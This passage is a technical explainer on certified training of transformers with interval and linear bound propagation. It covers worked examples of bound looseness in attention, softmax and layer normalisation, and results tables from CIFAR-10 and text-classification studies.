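# Certified training of transformers with interval and linear bound propagation

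## Training a network so that its robustness can be proved

Certified training methods train a neural network so that a computer can afterwards prove that the network's answer stays the same however an input changes within stated limits. The limits might allow every pixel of a photograph to become slightly lighter or darker, or a few words of a film review to be replaced with synonyms. Researchers developed these methods because a change too small for a person to notice can turn a network's correct classification into a confident wrong one. Most of this work used convolutional networks, which classify images by sliding small filters across them. It is much less clear how well certified training works on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

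The *perturbation set* of an input contains every changed version of it on which the prediction must stay correct. For images, the set is usually a box, meaning that each pixel value may move up or down by at most ε. An ε of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight of the 255 brightness steps in each colour channel. For text, the set can contain every sentence made by replacing up to δ words with listed synonyms, where δ is the *substitution budget*.

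*Clean accuracy* is the share of unchanged test inputs that the network classifies correctly. *Verified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the network is proved to classify correctly over the whole perturbation set. Many papers call this "certified accuracy" or report its complement, "verified error". Verified accuracy depends on the proof method as well as the network, because a crude method can fail to prove that a safe input is safe. It is therefore a lower bound on the true share of safe inputs. Accuracy under attack, where an attack is a search for a harmful change, is an upper bound on that share.

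### Safe inputs without a proof

Crude proof methods can miss almost all of a network's robustness. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced auto_LiRPA, an open-source library that computes bounds on the outputs of general PyTorch networks. One of the paper's tests used a transformer trained in the ordinary way to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative. It classified 82.0% of the test sentences correctly. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the proof method that needs the least computation, verified 0.6% of the sentences against a single synonym swap. A method that uses linear bounds and needs more computation verified 65.0% on the same network.

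Nearly two thirds of the sentences were therefore safe, but the interval bounds verified almost none of them. The cause is *looseness*, the amount by which a computed bound exceeds the true range. If the correct class never scores below its rival, but the computed bounds allow that it might, the proof fails. A better proof method does not always help. The same linear bounds verified nothing for an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word) with ordinary training and 84.9% clean accuracy.

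Certified training starts with a fixed proof method that takes little compute, and trains the network until that method can prove the network robust.

### The objective and its two bounds

Ideally, training would minimise the loss on the worst permitted version of each input. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, write this as a min-max problem, a formulation they take from earlier work by Madry and colleagues:

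$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, f for its outputs, y for the correct label, L for the loss and S(x) for the perturbation set of x. The inner maximum is the largest loss that any permitted change to x can cause. The outer minimum means that training adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible.

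Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, since the problem is NP-complete. One has to put something cheaper in its place, and the substitute can lie below the true maximum or above it:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{adv}}),\, y\big) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in S(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big) \;\le\; \overline{L}(x, y)$$

Adversarial training uses the left-hand side. At each step an attack searches the perturbation set for a bad input x_adv, and the network trains on that. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the perturbation set. This training makes networks much harder to attack, but it does not prove them robust, because the attack can miss a bad input that exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably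 Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten eight and ε = 0.1. The network still classified the worst image found by PGD, run for 200 steps from ten random restarts, as an eight. Exhaustive search of the same perturbation set found an image that the network classified as a two.

Adversarial training does not make a network easy to verify. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its clean accuracy was 78.16%, and its accuracy under a strong suite of attacks at ε = 8/255 was 41.62%. He then ran a modern verifier on the first 500 test images, with up to 600 seconds for each, and it proved none of them robust. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez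 Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) had the same result with a similar network and stopped after ten images at 1,000 seconds each. Many of those images may be safe and the verifier may just need more time, or stronger attacks might break them. At present nobody can tell.

Certified training minimizes the right-hand side, called the *certified loss*, which is an upper bound on the training loss over the perturbation set, computed from bounds on the network's outputs. If the certified loss is small, the worst loss over that set is also small, even under attacks invented later. A large certified loss can mean that the network is vulnerable or only that the bounds are loose, and gradient descent can lower it by making the network more robust or by tightening the bounds.

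### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to get such bounds is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. For an image, each pixel's starting interval runs from its value minus ε to its value plus ε.

Suppose that the neurons of one layer have lower bounds l and upper bounds u, and that the next layer is affine: it multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b. (Convolutions and fully connected layers are both of this kind.) It is convenient to describe each interval by its centre μ and its radius r:

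$$\mu = \frac{u+l}{2}, \quad r = \frac{u-l}{2}, \qquad \mu' = W\mu + b, \quad r' = |W|\,r$$

The new bounds are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. The centre passes through the layer like any other input. The radius is multiplied by the absolute values of the weights, because in the worst case every input neuron is at whichever end of its interval moves the output furthest, so no contributions cancel.

The other common layer is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Because it never decreases as its input grows, applying it to both ends of the interval from l to u gives the output interval, from max(0, l) to max(0, u). The same method works for any increasing function.

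For a single neuron, these rules give exact bounds given its input intervals, but the bounds can become loose when the rules are applied through successive layers. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons that both compute ReLU(x), and an output that subtracts the second neuron from the first. The output is always zero. IBP gives each hidden neuron the interval from 0 to 1, with centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The output weights are 1 and −1, so IBP computes an output centre of 0 and a radius of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which gives the interval from −1 to 1. This interval is too wide because IBP does not track that the two neurons are always equal. In a deep network, IBP discards the relationships between neurons at every layer.

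IBP is attractive because it needs little computation, about two ordinary passes through the network. Xu and colleagues found that training a seven-layer convolutional network with it took 1.87 times as long as normal training. Gowal and colleagues showed that, with a suitable loss and schedule, training produces weights for which the interval bounds are fairly tight. Their networks beat those trained with more sophisticated bounds, although before 2018 most researchers had thought such crude bounds too weak to be of much use in training.

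### From intervals to a certified loss

Let the *margin* over a wrong class j be the score of the correct class minus the score of class j. The prediction is correct when every margin is positive. It is provably correct over the perturbation set when the lower bound of every margin, written $\underline{m}_j$, is positive. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, depends on the scores only through the margins and falls as any of them rises. Putting the lower bounds in place of the margins can therefore only increase it, and the result is the certified loss:

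$$\overline{L}(x,y) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-\underline{m}_j}\Big)$$

If the number is below log 2, about 0.69, the sum is below 1, so the lower bound on every margin is positive and the input is proved safe. With many classes, the formula adds some looseness of its own, because the sum combines the worst cases for all the margins even though different changes to the input may produce them. With two classes there is only one margin, so this looseness does not arise.

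Gowal and colleagues also tightened the bounds at the last layer by bounding the margin between two classes directly, rather than bounding each class's score and subtracting. Because the last layer is linear, the margin is a linear function of the layer before, with weights equal to the difference between the two classes' weights. Shared weights therefore cancel before absolute values are taken. This doesn't help in the small example above, where the output is one neuron minus another, because the cancellation would have to carry back through the ReLUs.

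Training on the certified loss from the first step tends to go badly. Gowal and colleagues therefore mixed it with the ordinary loss on the unchanged input:

$$\kappa\, L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + (1-\kappa)\,\overline{L}(x,y)$$

They began with κ = 1, which is ordinary training, and gradually lowered it to 1/2. They also increased the perturbation from zero to its full size during a phase here called *warm-up*, and they say this increase must be gradual. Zhang and colleagues report that pure IBP training frequently diverges.

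The alternative to intervals is to bound a neuron by linear functions of the input. Two functions of the form a·x + c bound the neuron's value from below and above everywhere in the perturbation set. Because these bounds keep x, terms that come from a shared input can cancel when neurons are combined. On the interval from −1 to 1, ReLU(x) lies between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2. When one neuron is subtracted from the other in the small example, the x/2 terms cancel and the output is bounded between −1/2 and 1/2, half the width of the IBP result. CROWN, a widely used method of this type, works in *backward mode*, substituting such bounds from the output back to the input. Zhang and colleagues' CROWN-IBP uses intervals, which take little compute, for all the intermediate neurons and one backward pass for the final margins. Its loss uses a weighted average of two lower bounds on the margins, (1 − β)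 times the one from IBP plus β times the one from CROWN-IBP. An average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the certified loss remains an upper bound on the true worst loss for any β between 0 and 1.

A bound that is usually tighter can be looser on a particular trained network. Zhang and colleagues used IBP to train a four-layer convolutional network on handwritten digits at ε = 0.3. Interval bounds failed to prove robustness for 10.68% of the test images, while CROWN, which is usually much tighter, failed for 65.26%. Training had fitted the network to interval bounds, so a verified accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which verifier produced it.

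### The record on convolutional networks

CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 is the usual hard test. In 2020, Xu and colleagues listed verified accuracies of 29.19% for IBP and 33.06% for CROWN-IBP. Gowal and colleagues had claimed a better figure for IBP, which Xu and colleagues describe as not easily reproducible. Later results are higher, but by less than one might expect.

Most of the newer methods combine a lower and an upper bound on the worst-case loss. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises a weighted sum of the loss on an attacked input and the certified loss from IBP. This sum is not itself an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so training carries no guarantee. A verifier must prove robustness afterwards by dividing hard cases into easier ones, which may take many minutes for a single image. Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network for the new one to imitate. The student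 matches the teacher's internal features in De Palma's CC-Dist and its output probabilities in AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues.

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned each of the older methods with the same automated search over training settings, using 300 trials per benchmark.

| Method, CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Verified accuracy | Figures from |
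|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, as of 2020 | 41.57% | 29.19% | Xu and colleagues |
| CROWN-IBP, as of 2020 | 45.98% | 33.06% | Xu and colleagues |
| MTL-IBP, 2025 benchmark | 54.28% | 35.41% | Melis and colleagues |
| IBP, retuned in 2026 | 52.59% | 35.09% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned in 2026 | 55.11% | 33.77% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CC-Dist, 2026 | 55.18% | 35.05% | De Palma |
| AD-CERT, 2026 | 53.69% | 35.84% | Melis and colleagues |
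| SortNet (not a ReLU network) | 54.84% | 40.39% | Melis and colleagues |

The best verified accuracy among ReLU networks is less than one percentage point above that of carefully tuned plain IBP. That gap is close to noise, since De Palma's figure is a mean over six runs with a margin of half a point either way, and a second run of AD-CERT by its developers gave 35.60%. SortNet is well ahead, but it is a special architecture whose output can never change faster than its input, and it does poorly at smaller perturbations. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this perturbation size has stalled. They add that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on held-out training images instead, the results were almost always worse, so the newer figures probably overstate their methods' performance somewhat.

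Certified training lowers clean accuracy. In the same results, De Palma's adversarially trained teacher has a clean accuracy of about 78%, and his certified student has 55%. At ε = 2/255 the trade-off is much better, and the newer methods do improve on IBP there. AD-CERT reaches 79.21% clean and 65.08% verified accuracy, against 67.49% and 55.99% for IBP in the 2025 benchmark. With a thousand classes, accuracies are far lower. On downscaled ImageNet images at ε = 1/255, Gowal and colleagues verified about 6% of images in 2018, and CC-Dist now verifies 14.12%, with a clean accuracy of 28.62%.

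Comparing these percentages with results on text requires some care, because the baselines differ. A network that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust, and its verified accuracy is 10% on CIFAR-10 but 50% on an evenly split two-class task, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones.

### The parts of a transformer block

A transformer takes in a sentence as a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word), and passes the list through a stack of similar blocks. Each block has two main parts, an attention layer and a feed-forward layer.

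In the attention layer, three weight matrices turn the vector of each token i into a *query* q_i, a *key* k_i and a *value* v_i. The query of one token meets the keys of all the tokens, and the outcome determines how much of each value flows to it:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_t e^{s_{it}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j p_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here s_ij is the *attention score* and d is the length of the query and key vectors. The middle formula, the *softmax*, turns the scores of one token into positive *attention weights* p_ij that add up to 1. The output o_i is the average of the values, weighted by p_ij. Most transformers run several of these computations, called heads, in parallel and combine their outputs with another weight matrix.

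The feed-forward layer treats each token separately and, in its basic form, consists of an affine layer, a ReLU and another affine layer. The attention layer and the feed-forward layer each have a *residual connection*, which adds the layer's input to its output, so a block adjusts the vectors it receives instead of replacing them. *Layer normalisation* keeps the numbers in a steady range. For each token, it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts the result with learned constants. To classify a sentence, a final affine layer computes the class scores from one token's vector or from the average of all the tokens' vectors.

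The two IBP rules already handle much of a transformer. Queries, keys and values come from affine maps, the feed-forward layer consists of affine maps and a ReLU, and a residual connection only requires adding lower bounds to lower bounds and upper bounds to upper bounds. But an affine layer multiplies varying numbers by fixed weights, whereas an attention score is a product of a query and a key that both vary over the perturbation set, and the attention output multiplies varying weights by varying values. Softmax and layer normalisation also divide by varying quantities.

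## How intervals pass through an attention layer

### The box around a word and its substitutes

For an image, ε directly supplies the starting intervals for IBP. A list of synonyms supplies only a handful of separate points, because each word has its own vector, called its *embedding*, and no word lies between "good" and "fine". Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, enclose the points in the smallest box that holds them all. Let S_i contain the original word at position i and its permitted substitutes, and let e(w)_c be entry c of the embedding of word w. The limits of the box are then

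$$l_{ic} = \min_{w \in S_i} e(w)_c, \qquad u_{ic} = \max_{w \in S_i} e(w)_c$$

The box contains many points that are not the embedding of any permitted word. Suppose "good" has the embedding (1, 3) and its only substitute, "fine", has (3, 1). The box runs from 1 to 3 in both entries, so it also includes (1, 1) and (3, 3), which belong to neither word. A neuron that adds the two entries outputs 4 for both words, but IBP gives it the interval from 2 to 6. The mismatch is much larger in realistic dimensions. Jia and colleagues take at most eight neighbouring words as substitutes, so a box in 64 dimensions holds at most nine permitted words but can have 2⁶⁴ corners.

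How tightly the box fits depends on how the embeddings are oriented relative to the coordinate axes. If an earlier layer had replaced each embedding in the example by its sum and difference, the words would sit at (4, −2) and (4, 2). The box around them would have no width in the first entry, so the bounds would give the sum as exactly 4. Jia and colleagues use this by passing each pretrained word vector through a small learned layer before they draw the box. Measured relative to the spread of the whole vocabulary, the new boxes were narrower than those around the original vectors for 78.2% of the words that have substitutes after certified training of a convolutional network, compared with 54.5% after ordinary training. When they left out the learned layer, or drew the box before it, they could not get the network above 52.2% verified accuracy on a two-class task.

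Giving all synonyms the same embedding would shrink the box to a point, but it would also merge words with different meanings, because synonyms of synonyms would have to share that embedding too. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary would end up with one shared embedding, among them "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

The box has to be formed before the network combines different words, but it can be formed after any processing of single words. In a transformer's first block, each query, key and value depends on only one word, so one could run every substitute for that word through the affine maps and take the smallest and largest results. The resulting intervals are never wider than those from passing the box through the maps. This no longer works from the second block on, because every vector there depends on the whole sentence.

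During warm-up, Jia and colleagues multiply the distance from the original word's embedding to each side of the box by a factor that rises from 0 to 1, so the box grows from a single point to its full size.

IBP gives every position its box at the same time. The advantage is that one pass covers a very large number of sentences. Jia and colleagues count a median of 10³¹ permitted versions per film review in their data, and 10²⁷¹ for the largest. But the pass also covers sentences that a substitution budget forbids, because each position has its own intervals, which don't record how many other positions have changed. Xu and colleagues therefore get the same IBP result for a transformer whatever the budget. On their ordinarily trained network, IBP verified 0.6% whether the budget allowed one substitution or six.

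An earlier method for convolutional networks accounts for the budget in IBP. It treats a sentence with δ swapped words as an average of δ sentences, each with a single swapped word whose embedding has moved δ times as far. This can help when the first layer is affine and combines neighbouring words, because the method then considers only one exaggerated swap at a time. But a transformer first processes each position separately, so, as Xu and colleagues point out, the method is worse than ignoring the budget because every position receives an interval δ times as wide.

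### Products, softmax and the weighted sum

The affine rule turns each box into intervals for the query, the key and the value at that position. Take one of the products that make up an attention score, with a query entry between l₁ and u₁ and a key entry between l₂ and u₂. Jia and colleagues compute the four corner products and keep the smallest and the largest:

$$C = \{\, l_1 l_2,\; l_1 u_2,\; u_1 l_2,\; u_1 u_2 \,\}, \qquad \min C \;\le\; q\,k \;\le\; \max C$$

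Checking the four corners is enough because the product is linear in each factor when the other is fixed, so its extremes lie at the endpoints. Any corner can give the minimum or maximum, depending on the signs. If a query entry q lies between −1 and 2 and a key entry k lies between −3 and 1, the lowest product is 2 × (−3) = −6 and the highest is (−1) × (−3) = 3. The lower and upper bounds on a full attention score are the sums of the corresponding bounds on its d products, divided by √d.

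In a product of two intervals, the output radius grows faster than linearly with the input radii, unlike in an affine layer. If the intervals have centres μ₁ and μ₂ and radii r₁ and r₂, the product differs from μ₁μ₂ by at most |μ₁|r₂ + |μ₂|r₁ + r₁r₂. Doubling both radii doubles the first two terms but quadruples the last, which is negligible when the intervals are narrow and dominates when they are wide.

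Jia and colleagues developed these rules for LSTMs and for an older attention model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. In their experiments, only the second sentence could change, so one of the two vectors in every attention score was fixed and the four-corner rule reduced to the affine one. A transformer compares a sentence with itself, so both vectors in a score can vary.

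For softmax, Jia and colleagues use the fact that an attention weight rises with its own score and falls with every other score. The largest possible weight therefore has its own score at the upper end and all the others at the lower end. For the smallest weight it is the reverse:

$$\overline{p}_{ij} = \frac{e^{\overline{s}_{ij}}}{e^{\overline{s}_{ij}} + \sum_{t \neq j} e^{\underline{s}_{it}}}, \qquad \underline{p}_{ij} = \frac{e^{\underline{s}_{ij}}}{e^{\underline{s}_{ij}} + \sum_{t \neq j} e^{\overline{s}_{it}}}$$

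Lines above and below a symbol mark its upper and lower bound. For any single weight these bounds are exact, provided that the scores can move independently within their intervals. Taken literally, the first formula needs a different sum for each weight. Jia and colleagues rewrite its denominator as

$$e^{\overline{s}_{ij}} - e^{\underline{s}_{ij}} + \sum_t e^{\underline{s}_{it}}$$

so that all the weights of one token share the same sum, and they work with logarithms to keep large scores from overflowing.

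The attention output needs only the product rule again. For one entry of the value vectors, each term is a weight times a value. Weights are never negative, so two corners suffice for each bound:

$$\overline{o}_i = \sum_j \max\big(\underline{p}_{ij}\overline{v}_j,\; \overline{p}_{ij}\overline{v}_j\big), \qquad \underline{o}_i = \sum_j \min\big(\underline{p}_{ij}\underline{v}_j,\; \overline{p}_{ij}\underline{v}_j\big)$$

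The added training time is modest. Jia and colleagues report that, across their architectures, one pass through the training data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training.

### Two tokens, worked through

In a small example, an attention head with one-dimensional vectors processes a sentence of two tokens. The first token's query is 1, the keys are 2 and 0, and the values are 5 and 4. Without perturbation, the scores are 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is about 4.88.

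Now let all five numbers vary by 0.1 in either direction. The query lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the first key between 1.9 and 2.1, so the first score lies between 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 and 1.1 × 2.1 = 2.31. The second key lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the second score between −0.11 and 0.11. The first weight is smallest when the scores are 1.71 and 0.11:

$$\frac{e^{1.71}}{e^{1.71}+e^{0.11}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.60}} \approx 0.832$$

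The first attention weight is largest, about 0.918, when the two scores are 2.31 and −0.11. It therefore lies between 0.832 and 0.918, and the second weight lies between 0.082 and 0.168. With values in [4.9, 5.1] and [3.9, 4.1], the upper bound on the output is 0.918 × 5.1 + 0.168 × 4.1 ≈ 5.37, and the lower bound is 0.832 × 4.9 + 0.082 × 3.9 ≈ 4.40.

An output of 5.37 is impossible because no average of the values can exceed 5.1. The rules produce 5.37 by combining a first weight of 0.918 with a second weight of 0.168, which add up to 1.086 instead of 1.

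The correct calculation uses the same intervals for the scores and values but requires the weights to add up to 1. The output is then largest when both values are at their upper bounds and the first weight is as large as possible, which gives 0.918 × 5.1 + 0.082 × 4.1 ≈ 5.02. The smallest output is 0.832 × 4.9 + 0.168 × 3.9 ≈ 4.73. The interval rules give a range about 3.4 times as wide. The table shows the same calculation for changes of up to 0.5.

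| Quantity | All inputs ±0.1 | All inputs ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First score | 1.71 to 2.31 | 0.75 to 3.75 |
| Second score | −0.11 to 0.11 | −0.75 to 0.75 |
| First weight | 0.832 to 0.918 | 0.500 to 0.989 |
| Second weight | 0.082 to 0.168 | 0.011 to 0.500 |
| Output, interval rules | 4.40 to 5.37 | 2.29 to 7.69 |
| Output, weights adding up to 1 | 4.73 to 5.02 | 4.00 to 5.49 |
| Output, both scores also using the same query | 4.73 to 5.02 | 4.12 to 5.49 |

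At ±0.5 both ends of the interval bound are impossible, since the two values together span only 3.5 to 5.5.

### Weights treated as independent

Most of the excess width in the example comes from letting the two weights vary independently. This adds more width when the values are far from zero, as both are here. Subtracting 4 from each value makes them 1 and 0 and lowers the true output by exactly 4, because the weights add up to 1. The next affine layer can add the 4 back through its constant term, so the network computes the same function as before. At ±0.1, this shift removes nearly all the excess width, and the interval rules now give an output between 0.73 and 1.03, against a correct range of 0.73 to 1.02.

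The formulas imply that two networks that agree on every input can have very different interval bounds. It is only conjecture that certified training would find the one with tighter bounds by itself, although tighter bounds lower the certified loss.

With more tokens the weights can break their rule more badly. Suppose that a token attends to n tokens whose scores all have the same centre and the radius r. The upper bounds on its weights add up to

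$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-2r}}$$

which approaches e²ʳ as the sentence grows. For 32 tokens, the longest input that Xu and colleagues allow, and r = 1, the upper bounds add up to about 6.2 and the lower bounds to 0.14. If every value were exactly 5, with no uncertainty at all, the output would have to be 5. The interval rules would put it between 0.7 and 30.8. The sum can never exceed n, but up to that limit the damage grows exponentially with the width of the score intervals. The weight bounds also flatten out near 0 and 1 when the scores are wide, which matters for the gradients that training depends on.

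### Dependence that intervals forget

The other source of looseness is that intervals do not capture the dependence between queries, keys and values, which all come from the same embeddings. The small ReLU network had the same problem.

In the example, the interval rule computes the smallest first weight using a query of 0.9 in the first score and 1.1 in the second. This is impossible because both scores use the same query, and the last row of the table corrects the mistake. At ±0.1 the correction doesn't change the result to two decimal places. At ±0.5 it raises the lower end from 4.00 to 4.12, because the two scores always differ by at least 0.5, whereas the intervals allow them to be equal.

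Interval bounds can be loose after the softmax because they don't track how the scores vary together. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax output unchanged. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, and a perturbation shifts both by the same amount, up to 1 in either direction. Each weight stays at exactly 0.5, but interval propagation also includes cases where one score rises while the other falls, so it bounds each weight between 0.12 and 0.88. Such common shifts arise when one word changes and its new query has a larger or smaller component along a direction that all the keys share.

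A token also attends to itself, so its query and key vary together. If both equal some number x between −1 and 1, their product x² lies between 0 and 1, but the four-corner rule returns the interval from −1 to 1. The example leaves out this loss of precision because it lets the query, keys and values vary separately. In a real network, the true range may therefore be even narrower than the one in the last row.

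The two sources of looseness call for different remedies. Better arithmetic on the same intervals can make the weights add up to 1, and methods for verifying trained networks already do something similar. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) tightens softmax for verifiers that use linear bounds. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) computes the exact optimum over the box of scores and proves that score intervals alone cannot give a tighter bound. Tighter bounds require information about how the scores vary with each other and with the values, which IBP has already discarded by this point.

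### Dividing by an uncertain spread

Layer normalisation gives interval bounds even more trouble than attention does. For a vector x with d entries it computes

$$f(x)_c = w_c\,\frac{x_c - \mu}{\sigma} + b_c, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{c}(x_c-\mu)^2 + \varepsilon_s}$$

where μ is the mean of the entries, w and b are learned constants, and ε_s is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, the first method for verifying transformers, trace the problem to the squares. If the interval of x_c − μ includes zero, the lower bound on its square is zero. When this happens to many entries, the lower bound on σ becomes very small, and dividing by it makes the upper bound on the result very large.

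The bound on a normalised entry can grow suddenly as the input intervals widen. Suppose that half of the entries, after subtracting the mean, are 1 and the other half are −1, so that σ is 1. If each can vary by ±0.5, σ is at least 0.5, and the bound on a normalised entry is 1.5 / 0.5 = 3. If each can vary by ±1, every interval touches zero, and only ε_s keeps the lower bound on σ above zero. With a common setting of ε_s = 0.00001, the bound on a normalised entry is about 630. The true value cannot exceed √(d − 1), which is below 8 for a vector of d = 64 entries, because a large entry also makes σ large. Interval propagation misses this limit because it bounds the entry and σ separately.

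Shi and colleagues removed the division by σ from the network's layer normalization, leaving f(x) = w(x − μ) + b. Subtracting the mean is an affine operation, so the normalization becomes affine and the ordinary rule for affine layers applies.

They tested the change on small transformers, trained from scratch with ordinary training to classify reviews. For each test sentence, they changed the embedding of one word and used linear bounds to compute the *certified radius*, the largest distance the embedding could move with the prediction still proved safe. They compared this with the distance to the nearest word in the vocabulary that changed the prediction. The table gives their averages for Euclidean distance.

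| Data and depth | Normalisation | Clean accuracy | Certified radius as a share of the distance to the nearest harmful word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, one layer | standard | 91.7% | 0.13% |
| Yelp, one layer | without σ | 91.5% | 48% |
| Yelp, two layers | standard | 92.0% | 0.016% |
| Yelp, two layers | without σ | 91.5% | 14% |
| SST, one layer | standard | 83.0% | 0.08% |
| SST, one layer | without σ | 83.2% | 69% |
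| SST, two layers | standard | 82.5% | 0.017% |
| SST, two layers | without σ | 83.5% | 50% |

Removing the division by σ improved the certified share by a factor of several hundred or more, and raised or lowered clean accuracy by at most one percentage point. Leaving out layer normalisation altogether worked about as well. The radii are averages over only ten correctly classified sentences per data set, but the effect is far too large for that to matter. The experiment does not show whether a deep transformer would still train well without the division, since none of the models tested had more than three layers. Xu and colleagues made the same change in the one-layer transformer they used for certified training, so their results are also for a modified architecture.

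Even without σ, interval bounds loosen quickly with each layer. Every output of an attention layer depends on every word, so changing one word makes the vectors at all positions uncertain, and the next layer multiplies these uncertain vectors together. On the Yelp networks of Shi and colleagues, which were not trained against interval bounds, the average radius that IBP could certify was 0.00031 with one layer, 0.00000022 with two and 0.0000000007 with three. Linear bounds certified 0.48, 0.15 and 0.07, while the nearest harmful word was at a distance of about 1 for all three.

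## Why a loss built on these intervals is hard to optimise

Loose bounds at the start of training would do little harm if gradient descent could reliably tighten them. That depends on the gradients of the bounds, which follow from the interval rules for attention. The calculations in the next two subsections are derived from those rules, not from measurements on trained networks.

### Gradients through the softmax bounds

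With two tokens, the upper bound on the first attention weight depends on a single number, the upper end of the first score minus the lower end of the second:

$$\overline{p}_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\overline{s}_1-\underline{s}_2)}}$$

This is the sigmoid function, which has slope a(1 − a) where its value is a. The lower bound has the same form but uses the opposite ends of the two score intervals. The table extends the worked example with query 1 and keys 2 and 0 to larger changes. Each slope is how fast the bound changes with the score difference.

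| First attention weight | Inputs ±0.1 | Inputs ±0.5 | Inputs ±1 | Inputs ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 0.918 | 0.989 | 0.9997 | 1.0000 |
| Slope of the upper bound | 0.075 | 0.011 | 0.0003 | 0.00000002 |
| Lower bound | 0.832 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.00005 |
| Slope of the lower bound | 0.140 | 0.250 | 0.105 | 0.00005 |

As the interval widens from ±0.1 to ±0.5, the upper bound loses most of its slope, so little gradient passes back through it to the queries and keys. But the lower bound is steepest at ±0.5, so it still provides a usable gradient for training. By ±2 both bounds are flat. The weight could be almost anything between 0 and 1, and small changes to the queries or keys don't alter that. With more tokens, the slope for a token's own score is still a(1 − a), and the slopes for all the other scores add up to −a(1 − a).

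The bound depends very differently on the values. If they are positive, the upper bound on the output rises with the upper end of each value at a rate equal to the upper bound on that value's weight. In an ordinary forward pass, these rates are the attention weights, which add up to 1. In the bound, they add up to about 1.49 at ±0.5, and to the number of tokens once the bounds are flat. When the score intervals are very wide, gradient descent therefore strongly shrinks the values and does almost nothing to narrow the score intervals, even though those intervals made the bound loose.

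### Products that switch corners and widths that multiply

The gradient of the four-corner rule for products jumps when a different corner gives the largest product. In the earlier example, with a query entry between −1 and 2 and a key entry between −3 and 1, the largest product is 3, from the two lower ends. If training raises the lower end of the key past −2, the largest product becomes 2 × 1 = 2, from the two upper ends. At that switch, the effect of moving the whole query interval upwards changes from lowering the upper bound at a rate of 2 to raising it at a rate of 1.

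Gradient descent can handle the jumps in ReLU gradients, but a ReLU only switches a signal on or off, whereas a corner switch can reverse its sign. The gradient with respect to the query's centre is therefore erratic, but the gradient with respect to its width never changes sign, because narrowing an interval can't loosen an interval bound. Summed over many entries and examples, the consistent part of the gradient pushes towards narrower intervals everywhere.

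The two products in an attention layer also make the intervals grow quickly. Suppose that the centres of the query and key entries are random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that every entry has a small radius r. The product rule then gives an attention score a radius of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{c=1}^{d}\big(|\mu_{q,c}|+|\mu_{k,c}|\big)\,r \;\approx\; 1.6\,\sqrt d\; r$$

For d = 64, a radius of r on each query and key entry becomes nearly 13r on the attention score, so a radius of 0.1 becomes about 1.3. Dividing by √d keeps ordinary scores at a steady size because random terms largely cancel in a sum, but the intervals still widen with d because their worst cases add up without cancelling. With a score radius of 1.3 and equal score centres, the upper bounds on the attention weights for 32 tokens add up to more than 9.

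Softmax caps each attention weight at 1, which limits how much the intervals can grow in a single layer. With values centred on zero, a layer of 32 tokens can still overstate the range of its output by a factor of 32, and the next layer takes the widened interval as its input. During backpropagation, gradients through the values grow by similar factors, while gradients through the attention scores shrink.

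*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) measured how loose different bounds are when used to verify a single attention head. Interval bounds on the attention weights, even combined with the exact range of each value, were 9.5 to 28 times looser than the paper's own certificate, depending on the test and the number of keys.

### A constant output as an easy way out

A two-class network that gives both classes the same score on every input always has a margin of zero. No change to the input affects this margin, so the certified loss is log(1 + e⁰) = ln 2, about 0.69. An untrained network with loose bounds has a much higher certified loss, about 20 if the lower bound on its margin is −20. Gradient descent can remove nearly all of that loss by shrinking the weights, before the network has learned anything about the task.

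It is possible to say when this escape is attractive. Multiply the last layer by a factor c ≥ 0, which multiplies the lower bound on every margin by c as well. Over N training examples, the average certified loss is

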